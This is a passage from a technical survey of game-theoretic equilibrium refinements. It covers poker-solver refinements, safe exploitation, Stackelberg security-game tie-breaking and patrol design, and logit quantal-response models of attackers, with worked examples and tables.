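| Goofspiel, 4 ranks | 13,824 | 5.5 s | 25.7 s | 55.7 s |
| Liar's Dice | 147,420 | 26.9 s | 2 min 18 s | 11 min 2 s |
| Libratus endgame | 21,599,932 | 19 min 36 s | failed | failed |

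Farina and Sandholm report that the one-sided method was roughly four to five times faster than the two-sided quasi-perfect version. That matches the figures for Player 1, but for Player 2 in Leduc poker it was only 1.5 to 2.5 times faster. The one-sided method succeeded most clearly in the endgame, where it was the only method to find strategies for both players. Refined strategies still took 10 to 100 times longer to compute than ordinary equilibria.

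To find out whether the refinement earns more, Farina and Sandholm needed opponents who make mistakes. They took them from counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), an algorithm that approaches equilibrium by playing against itself many times. They stored its strategies over 10,000 rounds of training and played both the refined strategies and ordinary equilibria from two commercial solvers against them. The refined strategies usually earned more. The gain was around 1% of the game's value or less in Goofspiel, but in the endgame it could be several times the game's value. (These percentages can exaggerate, since a small gain looks large in a game whose value is close to zero.)

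The ordinary equilibria sometimes did better, for example against some of the opponents in Liar's Dice, because a solver has to choose some strategy at unreached positions, and its arbitrary choice may happen to exploit a particular opponent's weakness. Farina and Sandholm call their experiment a first smoke test and say it doesn't show that refinements bring significant advantages against people. An unfinished algorithm may make quite different mistakes from a tired card player. They also mention earlier tests on small poker games in which merely avoiding dominated strategies did as well as trembling-hand refinements, with a fraction of the computation.

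All of these computations rely on linear programming, which treats the game as one large optimisation problem. The strongest poker programs instead improve a strategy gradually over many passes through the game tree. Bernasconi, Marchesi and Trovò (2022), in *Last-Iterate Convergence to Trembling-Hand Perfect Equilibria*, devised the first method of this kind that converges to an exact perfect equilibrium in Selten's sense. They measured how much a player could gain by choosing better at each information set if play reached it. On average, this potential gain was orders of magnitude smaller than with CFR. In Goofspiel, however, their strategies were further from equilibrium in the ordinary sense, so preparing for unlikely positions can slow progress on the likely ones.

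Theoretical difficulty is no longer much of an obstacle in zero-sum games. Ganzfried (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, lists eight refinements that can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, including the one-sided version. He adds a ninth, which applies separately at each information set Myerson's rule that worse mistakes are rarer. For games in general, Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games*, proved that finding a proper equilibrium, with the rule applied to complete plans, is exactly as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. The failures in the table came from numerical instability.

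### Unreached positions that a flawless opponent reaches

Poker programs usually can't solve the whole game accurately in advance, so they compute a rough strategy for all of it, the *blueprint*, and recompute the rest of the game during play. If a program assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far, the new strategy can be more exploitable than the blueprint.

A *gadget game* prevents this. It adds a step in which the opponent, knowing their own cards, chooses either to play the rest of the game or to stop. An opponent who stops receives what a best response to the blueprint would have earned from there. Any equilibrium of the gadget game gives a strategy that is no more exploitable than the blueprint, but the game often has infinitely many equilibria. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) found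 that some are much better than others, even against a perfectly rational opponent.

In their simplest example, Player 2 secretly chooses heads or tails and Player 1 guesses which. Player 1 gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Player 1 can also forfeit and get −1, which is never sensible. Suppose the blueprint has Player 1 forfeit half the time and guess heads the other half. Player 1 then averages 0 if Player 2 chose heads and −1/2 if Player 2 chose tails.

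In the gadget game, Player 2 can stop and take the payoff it would get against the blueprint. If Player 1 keeps to the blueprint, Player 2 gains nothing by entering, so it can always stop. Player 1 then never gets a turn, and forfeiting half the time counts as a best response. In the real game, Player 2 can't stop, so Player 1 always gets a turn. A flawless opponent will then choose tails and hold Player 1 to −1/2, whereas guessing at random would have guaranteed Player 1 1/2.

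Kubíček and colleagues therefore require the opponent to enter each part of the game with a small probability that then shrinks to zero. Player 1 now loses something by forfeiting, so Player 1 always guesses and is sure of at least 0. This refinement is easier to compute than the general ones because the opponent needs to tremble only at the added step, not throughout the game. Kubíček and colleagues prove that for every equilibrium of the gadget game, some refined equilibrium guarantees at least as much against each hand the opponent might hold.

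Someone still has to choose the relative probabilities of the entries. Kubíček and colleagues suggest using the probabilities with which an opponent following the blueprint would reach them. A wrong choice may reduce the improvement, but the new strategy will still be no more exploitable than the blueprint.

They tested this on small versions of Goofspiel, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, with 45 blueprints for each game. In some cases, refinement cut exploitability by more than half compared with ordinary equilibria of the same gadget game. Refinement with the blueprint's probabilities did about as well as assuming that the opponent had followed the blueprint, but without the risk of doing worse than the blueprint. They have not yet tried the method on full-sized poker.

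Refinement can't repair every bad blueprint. Suppose a blueprint for rock-paper-scissors always plays rock. The gadget game requires the new strategy to do at least as well as the blueprint against each of the opponent's moves. Always playing rock is the only way to beat scissors every time, so the program keeps a strategy that always loses to paper.

### Gains that cost nothing and gains that carry a risk

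All equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game guarantee the same value, and a refinement only selects among them. It can therefore help a player profit from mistakes only when the player has more than one equilibrium strategy. Rock-paper-scissors has just one, playing each move a third of the time, and it averages 0 even against someone who always plays rock. A player who wants to do better must deviate from equilibrium and accept some risk.

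Suppose an opponent seems to play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

| Strategy | Average result if the estimate is right | Average result against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Each move 1/3 of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 1/6 | −1/3 |
| Always paper | 1/4 | −1 |

Always playing paper is the best response to the estimate of the opponent's play, but it loses every time to an opponent who plays scissors. The mixture of paper and rock keeps two thirds of the gain and reduces the risk to a third.

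The *restricted Nash response* is a standard way to find such compromises. It solves a modified game in which the opponent follows the estimated strategy with probability p and can play anything otherwise. The solution is an equilibrium strategy at p = 0 and a best response to the estimate at p = 1. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes an equivalent method, in which the player chooses the best response to the estimate among strategies whose guaranteed payoff is at most a fixed amount below the value of the game. The mixture of paper and rock is the solution when that amount is 1/3.

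In a Leduc poker example from Li and Huang's *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), p = 0.5 captured 46% of the gain from a full best response with only 6% of its exploitability. These figures varied widely between opponents, so their program doesn't rely on a fixed p. Before using a new strategy, it calculates how much a best-responding opponent could win from that strategy, and rejects it if the amount exceeds a set budget. A wrong estimate of the opponent's play can then reduce the gain but cannot push the expected loss past the budget. When Li and Huang instead mixed an equilibrium strategy with a full best response, using the same estimates and the same p, exploitability was more than 13 times the budget.

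In repeated games, a player can sometimes try to profit from an opponent's weaknesses while still expecting at least the value of the game, which Jeary and Turrini (2023) call safe exploitation in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*. The player can do this by risking only what it has gained in expectation from the opponent's earlier mistakes. If those mistakes have put the player 2 points ahead of the game's value, it can risk up to 2 points on exploiting a suspected weakness. For large games, where programs have only approximate equilibria, Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst result that the program's own strategy allows.

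A poker player can offset a loss in one hand with gains from earlier ones. This is much harder for a defender, because attacks are rare and a successful one may do damage that no number of failed attacks can make up for.

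## Commitment and the attacker's tie-breaking

The standard model of a defender who commits in public is a *Stackelberg game*, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 studied markets where one firm moves first. The defender is the leader and the attacker is the follower. The model also needs a rule for which target the attacker chooses when several are equally good for it.

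A *strong Stackelberg equilibrium* assumes that an indifferent follower does what is best for the leader. A *weak Stackelberg equilibrium* assumes that they do what is worst for the leader. If x is the commitment, BR(x) the follower's best responses to it and u the leader's expected payoff, the leader solves

strong: max over x of max over a in BR(x) of u(x, a)

weak: max over x of min over a in BR(x) of u(x, a).

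*Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker--Defender Attrition Game* (2025) calls the optimistic version standard in security games, though it may seem an odd choice for a defender.

### The tie in the patrol example

In the patrol example, the guard spends a share c of the time at A. The attacker values A at 2(1 − c) and B at c, so the attacker goes to A as long as c is below 2/3. The defender loses 1 − c from an attack on A and so should raise c. Above 2/3, the attacker goes to B and the defender loses 4c, which is more than 8/3. The strong equilibrium is therefore c = 2/3 with an attack on A, and the defender's predicted loss is 1/3.

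But at c = 2/3 the attacker is indifferent. If they toss a coin, the expected loss is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 8/3 = 1.5. If they choose B, it is 8/3, or about 2.67, which is eight times the predicted loss of 1/3.

| Guard's share of time at A | A's lead over B for the attacker | Expected loss from an attack on A | Expected loss from an attack on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0 | 0.33 | 2.67 |
| 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 2.64 |
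| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

A defender who backs off to c = 0.6 loses 0.4 against an exact attacker, slightly more than in the strong equilibrium, but gives the attacker a definite reason to choose A.

The example has no weak equilibrium. Just below 2/3, the defender can always reduce the loss by moving c closer to 2/3, and the loss approaches 1/3 without reaching it. At 2/3 itself, the loss rises to 2.67 if the attacker breaks the tie against the defender. In *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) say that security researchers use the strong version, which always exists, mainly because a weak equilibrium may not.

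### Why a tiny change usually breaks the tie

The usual defence of favourable tie-breaking is that the leader can arrange it. Suppose the leader wants a reply that ties for best at commitment x, and another commitment x′ makes that reply strictly best. The leader can play x with probability 1 − α and x′ with probability α. The follower's expected payoffs are weighted averages of their payoffs under x and x′, so the wanted reply is strictly best for any positive α.

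In the patrol example, keeping the guard at B all the time makes A strictly best for the attacker. If the defender does this 1% of the time and otherwise plays c = 2/3, the guard is at A for 0.99 × 2/3 = 0.66 of the time. A is then worth 0.68 to the attacker and B 0.66, while the predicted loss rises by less than 0.01.

Von Stengel and Zamir (2004) give the general result in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*. For all but exceptional payoffs, the payoff the leader gets if ties go the leader's way equals the payoff the leader can approach if ties go the other way, so the assumption about ties doesn't affect how much a leader can hope for. They also show that in these cases the leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

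These results apply to games with one leader and one follower. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010), von Stengel and Zamir report that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players. *Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov Regularization* (2026) notes that in a common class of games with several followers, the followers typically have many equilibria among themselves whatever the leader does, so a small change by the leader cannot force a single response.

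The argument can also fail under risk aversion. In an example from *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026), the follower's response in the optimistic equilibrium is an even mixture of two moves. At any other commitment where the follower has a unique response, that response is just one of the two moves, so small changes to the commitment can't bring the follower close to the mixture.

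### When patrol schedules block the change

In 2009, Christopher Kiekintveld and colleagues applied von Stengel and Zamir's argument to security games, and later researchers relied on it even where guards could not move freely. Guo and colleagues found that it can then fail. Suppose that one air marshal can fly either a route of three connecting flights or a separate fourth flight, and cannot skip part of the route. (The payoffs are from their example, and the story follows their remarks about air marshals.)

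| Flight | Attacker's payoff if unguarded | Attacker's payoff if guarded | Defender's payoff if unguarded | Defender's payoff if guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | −8 | −3 | 30 |

Let p be the share of days on which the marshal flies the route. Flights 1, 2 and 3 are worth 1 − 2p, 2(1 − 2p) and 3(1 − 2p) to the attacker. At p = 1/2 all three are worth 0 and flight 4 is worth −2. The strong equilibrium assumes the attacker picks flight 2, which gives the defender 50.

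The defender can't make flight 2 strictly best for the attacker. Flight 3 is better if p is below 1/2, and flight 1 is better if p is above 1/2.

| p | Attacker's best flight | Defender's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 3 | −0.04 |
| 0.50 | 1, 2 or 3 | 0, 50 or 0 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.65 | 4 | 8.55 |

A defender who expects 50 and makes a small change therefore ends up with about 0. The defender can induce at best about 8.79, by setting p just above 9/14 so that the attacker strictly prefers flight 4. Guo and colleagues call this solution an *inducible Stackelberg equilibrium*. It maximises the payoff that the defender can secure through arbitrarily small changes of commitment if the attacker breaks any remaining ties against the defender.

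If the marshal could leave flight 2 unguarded on one day in a hundred, its coverage would fall to 0.49. The flight would then be worth 0.04 to the attacker, and the other two flights on the route would still be worth 0. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if guards can drop any target from a patrol, every strong equilibrium in which the attacked target has some coverage is inducible. In practice guards often can't drop a target, for example when a patrol boat has to follow a fixed path.

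To find an inducible equilibrium, Guo and colleagues use a linear program for each target to find the commitment that gives it the largest lead over every other target. They remove any target whose largest lead is zero or less, then compute a strong equilibrium for the remaining targets. Targets that the attacker values equally under every patrol need an extra rule, which assumes the attacker picks the worst of them for the defender. The procedure took almost the same time as computing an ordinary strong equilibrium.

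In ten sets of random games with 400 to 800 targets, the strong equilibrium overstated the payoff the defender could secure in 18% to 38% of cases. In 4% to 14%, a different patrol would have secured more. A force that uses these overstated payoffs to decide how many guards to hire may hire too few.

These percentages probably exaggerate how often the exact problem arises. In the flight example, it depends on three flights becoming worthless to the attacker at the same value of p. If the attacker lost 1.99 instead of 2 when caught on flight 2, that flight would be strictly best for p between about 0.4975 and 0.5025, and the defender could expect about 50. If the attacker lost 2.01, flight 2 would never be a best response, and the defender would expect 8.79 even in the strong equilibrium. The random games drew payoffs from small whole numbers, which makes such coincidences more common.

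Even when the defender can make flight 2 strictly best, its lead over the other flights is at most 0.005. The defender would have to know the attacker's payoffs implausibly well to rely on so small a lead.

### Most mixed commitments rest on a tie

Ties at the best commitment also occur outside awkward schedules. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call a strong equilibrium *unstable* if, at the leader's commitment, the follower has another best response that gives the leader strictly less. The patrol c = 2/3 is unstable, with a gap of 2.67 − 0.33 = 2.33 between the two responses.

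Their main theorem fixes the follower's payoffs in a finite game and lets the leader's payoffs vary. For almost all leader payoffs, the optimal commitment is unique, and it is either

- pure, or
- mixed and unstable.

"Almost all" means the exceptions have probability zero if the payoffs come from any continuous distribution. If the follower's payoffs vary too, for almost all pairs of payoffs the unique optimal commitment is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.

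The small game from Korzhyk and colleagues in the opening section illustrates the proof. The follower prefers Left if the leader plays Top more than half the time, and Right if less than half the time. Within each range, the leader's payoff changes linearly with the probability of Top, so it is highest at an end of the range. The ends are the two pure commitments and the even mixture, where the follower is indifferent. At the even mixture, the leader gets 2.5 if the follower goes Right and 0.5 if the follower goes Left. These payoffs would be equal only if the leader's payoffs in the Left column had the same sum as those in the Right column, which has probability zero for randomly drawn payoffs.

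This does not contradict von Stengel and Zamir, whose result concerns the payoff that a leader can approach. Bulinski and colleagues ask what can happen at the optimal commitment itself. In the patrol example, the defender can get as close as they like to a loss of 1/3 however the attacker breaks ties, so the optimistic and pessimistic values are equal. But at c = 2/3 itself, an indifferent attacker can inflict a loss of 2.67. A defender should therefore treat 1/3 as a limit to approach and should not play c = 2/3.

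Bulinski and colleagues also bound how often the gap is small. If the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly between −W and W, the probability that the best commitment is mixed and has a gap of at most Δ is no more than a constant times Δ/W, where the constant depends only on the number of moves. A mixed optimum with a negligible gap is therefore rare when payoffs vary widely. Large gaps may still be uncommon, because the best commitment may be pure.

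Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover most security games. With one guard and ten targets, the defender's full payoff table has 100 entries but only 20 different payoffs, because a target's payoff depends only on whether the guard is there. Such tables are a negligible share of all tables. But Guo and colleagues give a direct reason to expect ties in security games: an efficient patrol avoids giving any target more coverage than it needs. Moving spare coverage to the attacker's favourite target makes that target less attractive until another is equally good.

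Zero-sum games avoid the problem, because all of the attacker's best responses cost the defender the same amount.

An unstable commitment is more dangerous for the defender when the attacker has to learn it by watching. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) considers a follower who sees a finite number of the leader's past moves. When the best commitment is mixed and the leader's payoff jumps at that commitment, the leader's loss doesn't shrink to zero as the number of observations grows.

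In the patrol example, suppose the attacker records where the guard is each day and acts on the observed share. At c = 2/3, the observed share is too high about half the time, however long the attacker watches, so about half of attacks are on B and the expected loss stays near 1.5. At c = 0.6, an attacker who watches for 30 days wrongly prefers B about 18% of the time, and the expected loss is about 0.75. After 100 days, these figures fall to 9% and 0.58, so the defender does better against a well-informed attacker than a poorly informed one.

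### Choosing among equally good patrols

When only one commitment is optimal, backing off from it lowers the defender's predicted payoff. Some games have many strong equilibria, all with the same predicted payoff, so a defender can gain protection by choosing among them without lowering that payoff. *Refinement of Strong Stackelberg Equilibria in Security Games* (An, Tambe and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with two guards and three targets.

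| Target | Attacker's payoff if uncovered | Attacker's payoff if covered | Defender's payoff if uncovered | Defender's payoff if covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 6 |

Target 3 is worth 8 to the attacker even when a guard is always there, so one guard should stay at target 3. The other only needs to cover target 1 at least a third of the time, which keeps target 1's value to the attacker at or below 8. Any such patrol gives the defender a payoff of 6 in a strong equilibrium, and standard software picks one of them arbitrarily.

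The choice of patrol matters if the attacker can't reach target 3. If the second guard is always at target 1, the attacker goes to target 2 instead, which gives the defender 2. If the second guard spends 75% of the time at target 1 and 25% at target 2, both targets are worth 6.75 to the attacker. The defender then gets 3.75 if the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour by attacking target 1, and 2.25 if the attacker chooses target 2. Splitting the guard's time is better for the defender in both cases.

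An and colleagues model an attacker who makes no mistakes but may be unable to hit some targets, perhaps because they couldn't get a ticket or a visa. Each target has a small chance of being out of reach, and the attacker chooses the best one available. The defender should therefore optimise against the attacker's first choice, then against the second without doing any worse against the first, and so on. As in Myerson's proper equilibrium, worse moves get a much lower priority, but here that is because the attacker resorts to a worse target only when all the better ones are out of reach, not because the attacker takes care to avoid costly mistakes.

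Their general algorithm follows this order:

1. Compute a strong equilibrium and note which target the attacker chooses.
2. Fix the coverage of that target and forbid the attacker to choose it.
3. Require every other target to be no more attractive than the one just removed, so that the original equilibrium still holds.
4. Solve the restricted game, and repeat until no targets or spare guards remain.

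A second algorithm does the same for games in which guards can go anywhere, but replaces the general solver with a quick calculation of which targets tie. With 250 targets, it took 0.2 seconds, while the general one took about eight minutes.

In 100 random games with five guards, the refined patrols gave the defender the same payoff as ordinary strong equilibria against the attacker's first choice, and a much higher payoff against the second to fifth choices. They also did better when An and colleagues added random noise to the attacker's payoffs, although the method wasn't designed for that.

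The defender cannot always get this protection without giving up some payoff. When guards can go anywhere, the strong equilibrium is unique if the defender runs out of guards before fully covering any of the attacker's best targets. The two-target patrol has only one strong equilibrium, so the defender must give up some payoff to gain robustness.

Restrictions on guards create more ties between the defender's strategies. In another example from An and colleagues, marshals at two airports can each board only flights from their own airport. The attacker's best flights all leave from one airport, so the marshal at the other can board any flight, or none, without changing the predicted payoff.

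But *Equilibrium Refinement in Security Games with Arbitrary Scheduling Constraints* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2018) showed that scheduling restrictions can also make the algorithm miss a better strategy. In the paper's zero-sum example, the defender loses 3, 3 and 6 if targets 1, 2 and 3, respectively, are attacked while unguarded, and nothing if they are guarded. One guard can cover targets 1 and 3 together, target 2 alone or target 3 alone. If the guard uses each option a third of the time, every target has an expected loss of 2. The algorithm may then fix the coverage of target 1 at 1/3, which leaves no room for improvement. Yet the guard could replace every visit to target 3 alone with a visit to targets 1 and 3. This cuts the expected loss at target 1 to 1 and leaves the other two unchanged.

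Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in zero-sum games by finding the smallest set of targets that tie for best in any strong equilibrium. If two equilibria have different sets of tied targets, playing each half the time leaves only the targets common to both tied, so there is a unique smallest set. In the example, it contains targets 2 and 3. Their method fixes the coverage of that set, leaves the coverage of target 1 free to improve, and repeats. For games that are not zero-sum, they use a slower recursive method.

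### Trembles when one player commits

Selten's trembles don't remove the tie in the two-target patrol. If the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, the best commitment is still c = 2/3 when mistakes are rare. Trembles are more useful in games with several moves, where a commitment also has to cover positions that play doesn't reach.

*Trembling-Hand Perfection in Extensive-Form Games with Commitment* (Farina, Marchesi and colleagues, 2018) begins with a game in which the leader can stop, which gives both players 5, or continue. If the leader continues, the follower can end the game, which gives the leader 10 and the follower 1, or return the move to the leader. If the follower returns the move, the follower gets 0 and the leader chooses a payoff of 0 or 1. The follower should end the game, so the leader expects 10 whichever final choice they commit to. A commitment to take 0 is therefore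 part of a strong equilibrium, although it loses the leader a point if the follower returns the move by mistake.

The obvious remedy is to add small trembles, find a strong equilibrium and let the trembles shrink to zero. But the result may not be a strong equilibrium of the original game. In another of their games, the follower moves first and either leaves or trusts the leader. The leader, who has committed in advance, then either rewards or cheats the follower. (The names of the moves are ours.)

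| Outcome | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Follower leaves | 1 | 1 |
| Follower trusts, leader rewards | 10 | 1 |
| Follower trusts, leader cheats | 0 | 0 |

Without trembles, the leader commits to rewarding trust. The follower gets 1 whether it trusts or leaves, so under favourable tie-breaking it trusts, and the leader gets 10. If the leader must cheat with probability at least ε, trusting gives the follower at most 1 − ε, so it leaves and the leader gets 1. This holds for every positive ε, so in the limit the follower still leaves, even though the leader always rewards trust. This limit is not a strong equilibrium, because favourable tie-breaking would give the leader 10.

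The leader can't fix this by changing the commitment slightly, because even always rewarding trust only makes the follower indifferent. If the follower got 1.01 from rewarded trust, the follower would still trust as long as the chance of cheating was below about 1%. The result also depends on the leader's slips, since a leader who never slipped could keep the 10 if the follower broke the tie in the leader's favour.

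Weak equilibria have the same difficulty, but in them trembles can help the leader. Suppose the follower can either stop, which gives both players 1, or continue and then choose between 1 and 0 for themselves, with the leader getting 0 either way. A follower who breaks ties against the leader will continue, because they can still get 1. But if they might choose 0 by mistake, stopping is strictly better for them, and the leader gets 1 instead of 0.

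Farina and colleagues solve the problem by allowing any rule for breaking ties. They define a *Stackelberg equilibrium* as a commitment and a best response for which some tie-breaking rule makes the commitment optimal. Equivalently, no other commitment would guarantee the leader a higher payoff regardless of how the follower broke ties. In the trust game, the outcome in which the follower leaves meets this condition, because the follower could leave after any commitment. Farina and colleagues prove that as trembles shrink to zero, Stackelberg equilibria of the perturbed games always have at least one limit, and every limit is a Stackelberg equilibrium of the original game.

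Even this wider definition allows only one outcome in the patrol example, c = 2/3 with an attack on A. Backing off to c = 0.6 doesn't satisfy it, because c = 0.65 also makes A strictly best for the attacker and loses the defender only 0.35. The definition leaves no room for a safety margin because it assumes that the follower sees the commitment exactly and never errs, so the leader has no reason to keep one.

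*Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Marchesi, Farina and colleagues, 2018) adapts van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium to commitment. The leader's plan must be optimal at every information set, and each player allows only for the other's future mistakes. Every such equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium in the wider sense. Marchesi and colleagues compute one by giving longer sequences of moves much smaller minimum probabilities, as in the one-sided refinement for game-playing programs.

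Their algorithm can approximate a solution in game trees with thousands of positions, but no efficient method solves every case unless P = NP. Farina and colleagues proved that, with or without trembles, it is NP-hard to decide whether a game tree has a Stackelberg equilibrium that gives the leader at least a stated payoff. By contrast, finding a strong Stackelberg equilibrium of an ordinary two-player payoff table takes polynomial time.

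## Quantal response, or mistakes that depend on their cost

Selten's trembles shrink to zero, so a defender can't use them to plan for an attacker who errs one time in ten. The defender needs a model in which mistakes keep a positive probability. The simplest is the fixed error rate used earlier, which doesn't depend on the patrol. In *quantal response*, the attacker is more likely to choose better moves but never certain to choose any particular one, and a mistake is less likely the more it lowers the attacker's payoff.

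The idea comes from psychology. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, describe experiments in which people judge which of two lights is brighter. People seldom err when one light is much brighter, but they come close to guessing as the difference disappears. Economists replaced brightness with expected payoff. In the usual version, called *logit*, an attacker who expects a payoff of Uⱼ from target j chooses it with probability

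P(j) = e^(λUⱼ) / Σₖ e^(λUₖ),

where the sum runs over all targets. The number λ is the *rationality parameter*. At λ = 0 every target is equally likely, and as λ grows the probability of the best target approaches 1.

The attack probabilities depend only on differences in payoff, because target j is e^(λ(Uⱼ − Uₖ)) times as likely to be attacked as target k. Suppose three targets are worth 1, 0.50 and 0.49, as in the earlier discussion of proper equilibrium. With λ = 5, the attacker chooses them with probabilities of 86.2%, 7.1% and 6.7%. Under Myerson's rule, attacks on the third target were vanishingly rare compared with attacks on the second, but here they are almost as common.

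### Two ways to derive the formula

One derivation assumes that the attacker misperceives payoffs. The attacker sees Uⱼ + ηⱼ instead of target j's true payoff Uⱼ, where ηⱼ is random noise, and picks the target that looks best. The noise is independent across targets and follows a Gumbel, or extreme-value, distribution, in which the probability that ηⱼ is below any number x is exp(−e^(−λx)).

If the noise on target j happens to be x, then target k looks worse than j with probability exp(−e^(−λ(x + Uⱼ − Uₖ))). Multiplying these probabilities over all the other targets, and averaging over x, gives

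P(j) = ∫ λe^(−λx) exp(−S e^(−λx)) dx, where S = Σₖ e^(λ(Uₖ − Uⱼ)).

Substituting z = e^(−λx) turns this into the integral of e^(−Sz) from zero to infinity, which is 1/S, the logit formula. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28/λ, so at λ = 5 the attacker typically misjudges each target by about a quarter of a point.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) point out in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that the noise can also represent things the player cares about but the analyst has left out. It can therefore represent an error of judgement or a mistaken view of the attacker's payoffs, but it represents a slip in execution less well.

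The other derivation assumes that the attacker knows the payoffs but finds it hard to act on them precisely. In van Damme's *control cost* model, which Velez and Brown (2018), in *Empirical equilibrium*, set out, a player chooses a probability pⱼ for each move and pays a cost f(pⱼ) for it. The cost rises without limit as a probability falls to zero, so nobody eliminates mistakes completely. At the player's best choice,

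Uⱼ − Uₖ = f′(pⱼ) − f′(pₖ)

for any two moves. Since f is convex, the move with the higher payoff gets the higher probability.

The logit formula needs a particular cost. Lars-Göran Mattsson and Jörgen Weibull derived it in 2002 from a cost based on relative entropy, which measures how far the chosen probabilities are from some default probabilities rⱼ. The player maximises

Σⱼ pⱼUⱼ − (1/λ) Σⱼ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/rⱼ),

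and the solution makes pⱼ proportional to rⱼe^(λUⱼ). If the defaults are all equal, this is the logit formula. A high λ now means that control is cheap, rather than that perception is accurate. Because both derivations lead to the same formula, data on choices alone can't show whether an attacker misjudges the targets or finds it costly to be careful.

### What λ measures

The value of λ depends on the units of payoff. If an analyst switches from dollars to cents, every payoff is multiplied by 100, and λ must be divided by 100 to keep the predictions the same. An estimate of λ therefore means little without the payoff scale. Some security models fit separate weights for how much attackers care about coverage, rewards and penalties. De Nittis and Trovò (2018), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, set λ to 1 in such a model because the weights already determine the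 scale.

If every target actually becomes ten times as valuable to the attacker, the logit formula predicts the same drop in errors as a tenfold increase in λ. Goeree and colleagues doubt that this is always realistic. An error of 25 cents is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. They cite experiments by Susan Laury and Charles Holt in which choices remained just as variable when payoffs rose from several dollars to several hundred.

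An older rule by the psychologist Duncan Luce fitted those experiments better. It makes the probability of a move proportional to its payoff raised to some power, so its predictions depend only on the ratios of payoffs and don't change when every payoff is multiplied by ten. But the rule works only for positive payoffs, and adding the same amount to every payoff changes its predictions, even though the addition gives the player no new reason to prefer one move to another.

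The value of λ can also change over time. Quantal response equilibrium theory usually treats it as a constant, but *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) argues that in a stable environment, experience should make a player's estimates more precise until the player's response is close to a best response. In some games, greater precision makes everyone's behaviour unstable, which makes payoffs harder to estimate. If the defender never changes the patrol, the stable case seems more likely, and λ should rise as attackers keep watching.

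### The patrol against a logit attacker

In the patrol example, where c is the guard's share of time at A, A's lead over B for the attacker is 2 − 3c. A logit attacker hits B with probability

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(λ(2 − 3c))).

The defender's expected loss is (1 − P(B))(1 − c) + P(B) × 4c. The table compares a logit attacker (λ = 5) with one who hits B by mistake 4.3% of the time regardless of the patrol.

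| Guard's share of time at A | Chance that the logit attacker hits B | Loss against the logit attacker | Loss against the fixed-rate attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 2/3 | 50% | 1.50 | 0.43 |
| 0.60 | 27% | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 7.6% | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 0.46 | 4.3% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 1.8% | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 0 | less than 0.01% | 1.00 | 0.96 |

As calculated earlier, the best c against any fixed error rate below 20% is just under 2/3. Against the logit attacker, it is about 0.46, with an expected loss of about 0.60.

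The difference arises because the defender can influence how often a logit attacker errs. Reducing c leaves A less protected, so the attacker prefers it to B by a wider margin. The defender loses more from each attack on A but suffers fewer of the much more damaging attacks on B. With a fixed error rate, reducing c would not make attacks on B less frequent.

At c = 0.46 these effects almost balance. If the defender raised c to 0.47 and the error rate stayed at 4.3%, the expected loss would fall by about 0.008. But the error rate rises to 5.0%, and each attack that goes to B instead of A increases the defender's loss by 1.35, so the extra errors add about 0.009.

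A defender who chooses the wrong error model can lose much more than expected. Suppose a defender has kept c at 0.46 for years and seen 4.3% of attacks go to B. The fixed-rate and logit models both fit this record perfectly. A defender who assumes a fixed error rate would move c to just under 2/3 and expect the loss to fall to 0.43. If the attackers follow the logit formula, half of attacks will now go to B, and the loss will rise to 1.50.

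The best patrol also depends on λ.

| λ | Best share of time at A | Chance of an attack on B | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 12% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 4% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 2% | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.63 | 0.3% | 0.38 |
| Infinite | approaching 2/3 | 0% | approaching 0.33 |

The loss is highest at a moderate λ, the same pattern that *Beyond Best Response* found in its model of computer networks. A completely random attacker hits B half the time, but the defender can respond by keeping the guard at B permanently. At λ = 1 the attacker is still drawn to A, so the defender has to divide the guard's time between A and B, and one attack in five goes to B.

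### Ties against a nearly exact attacker

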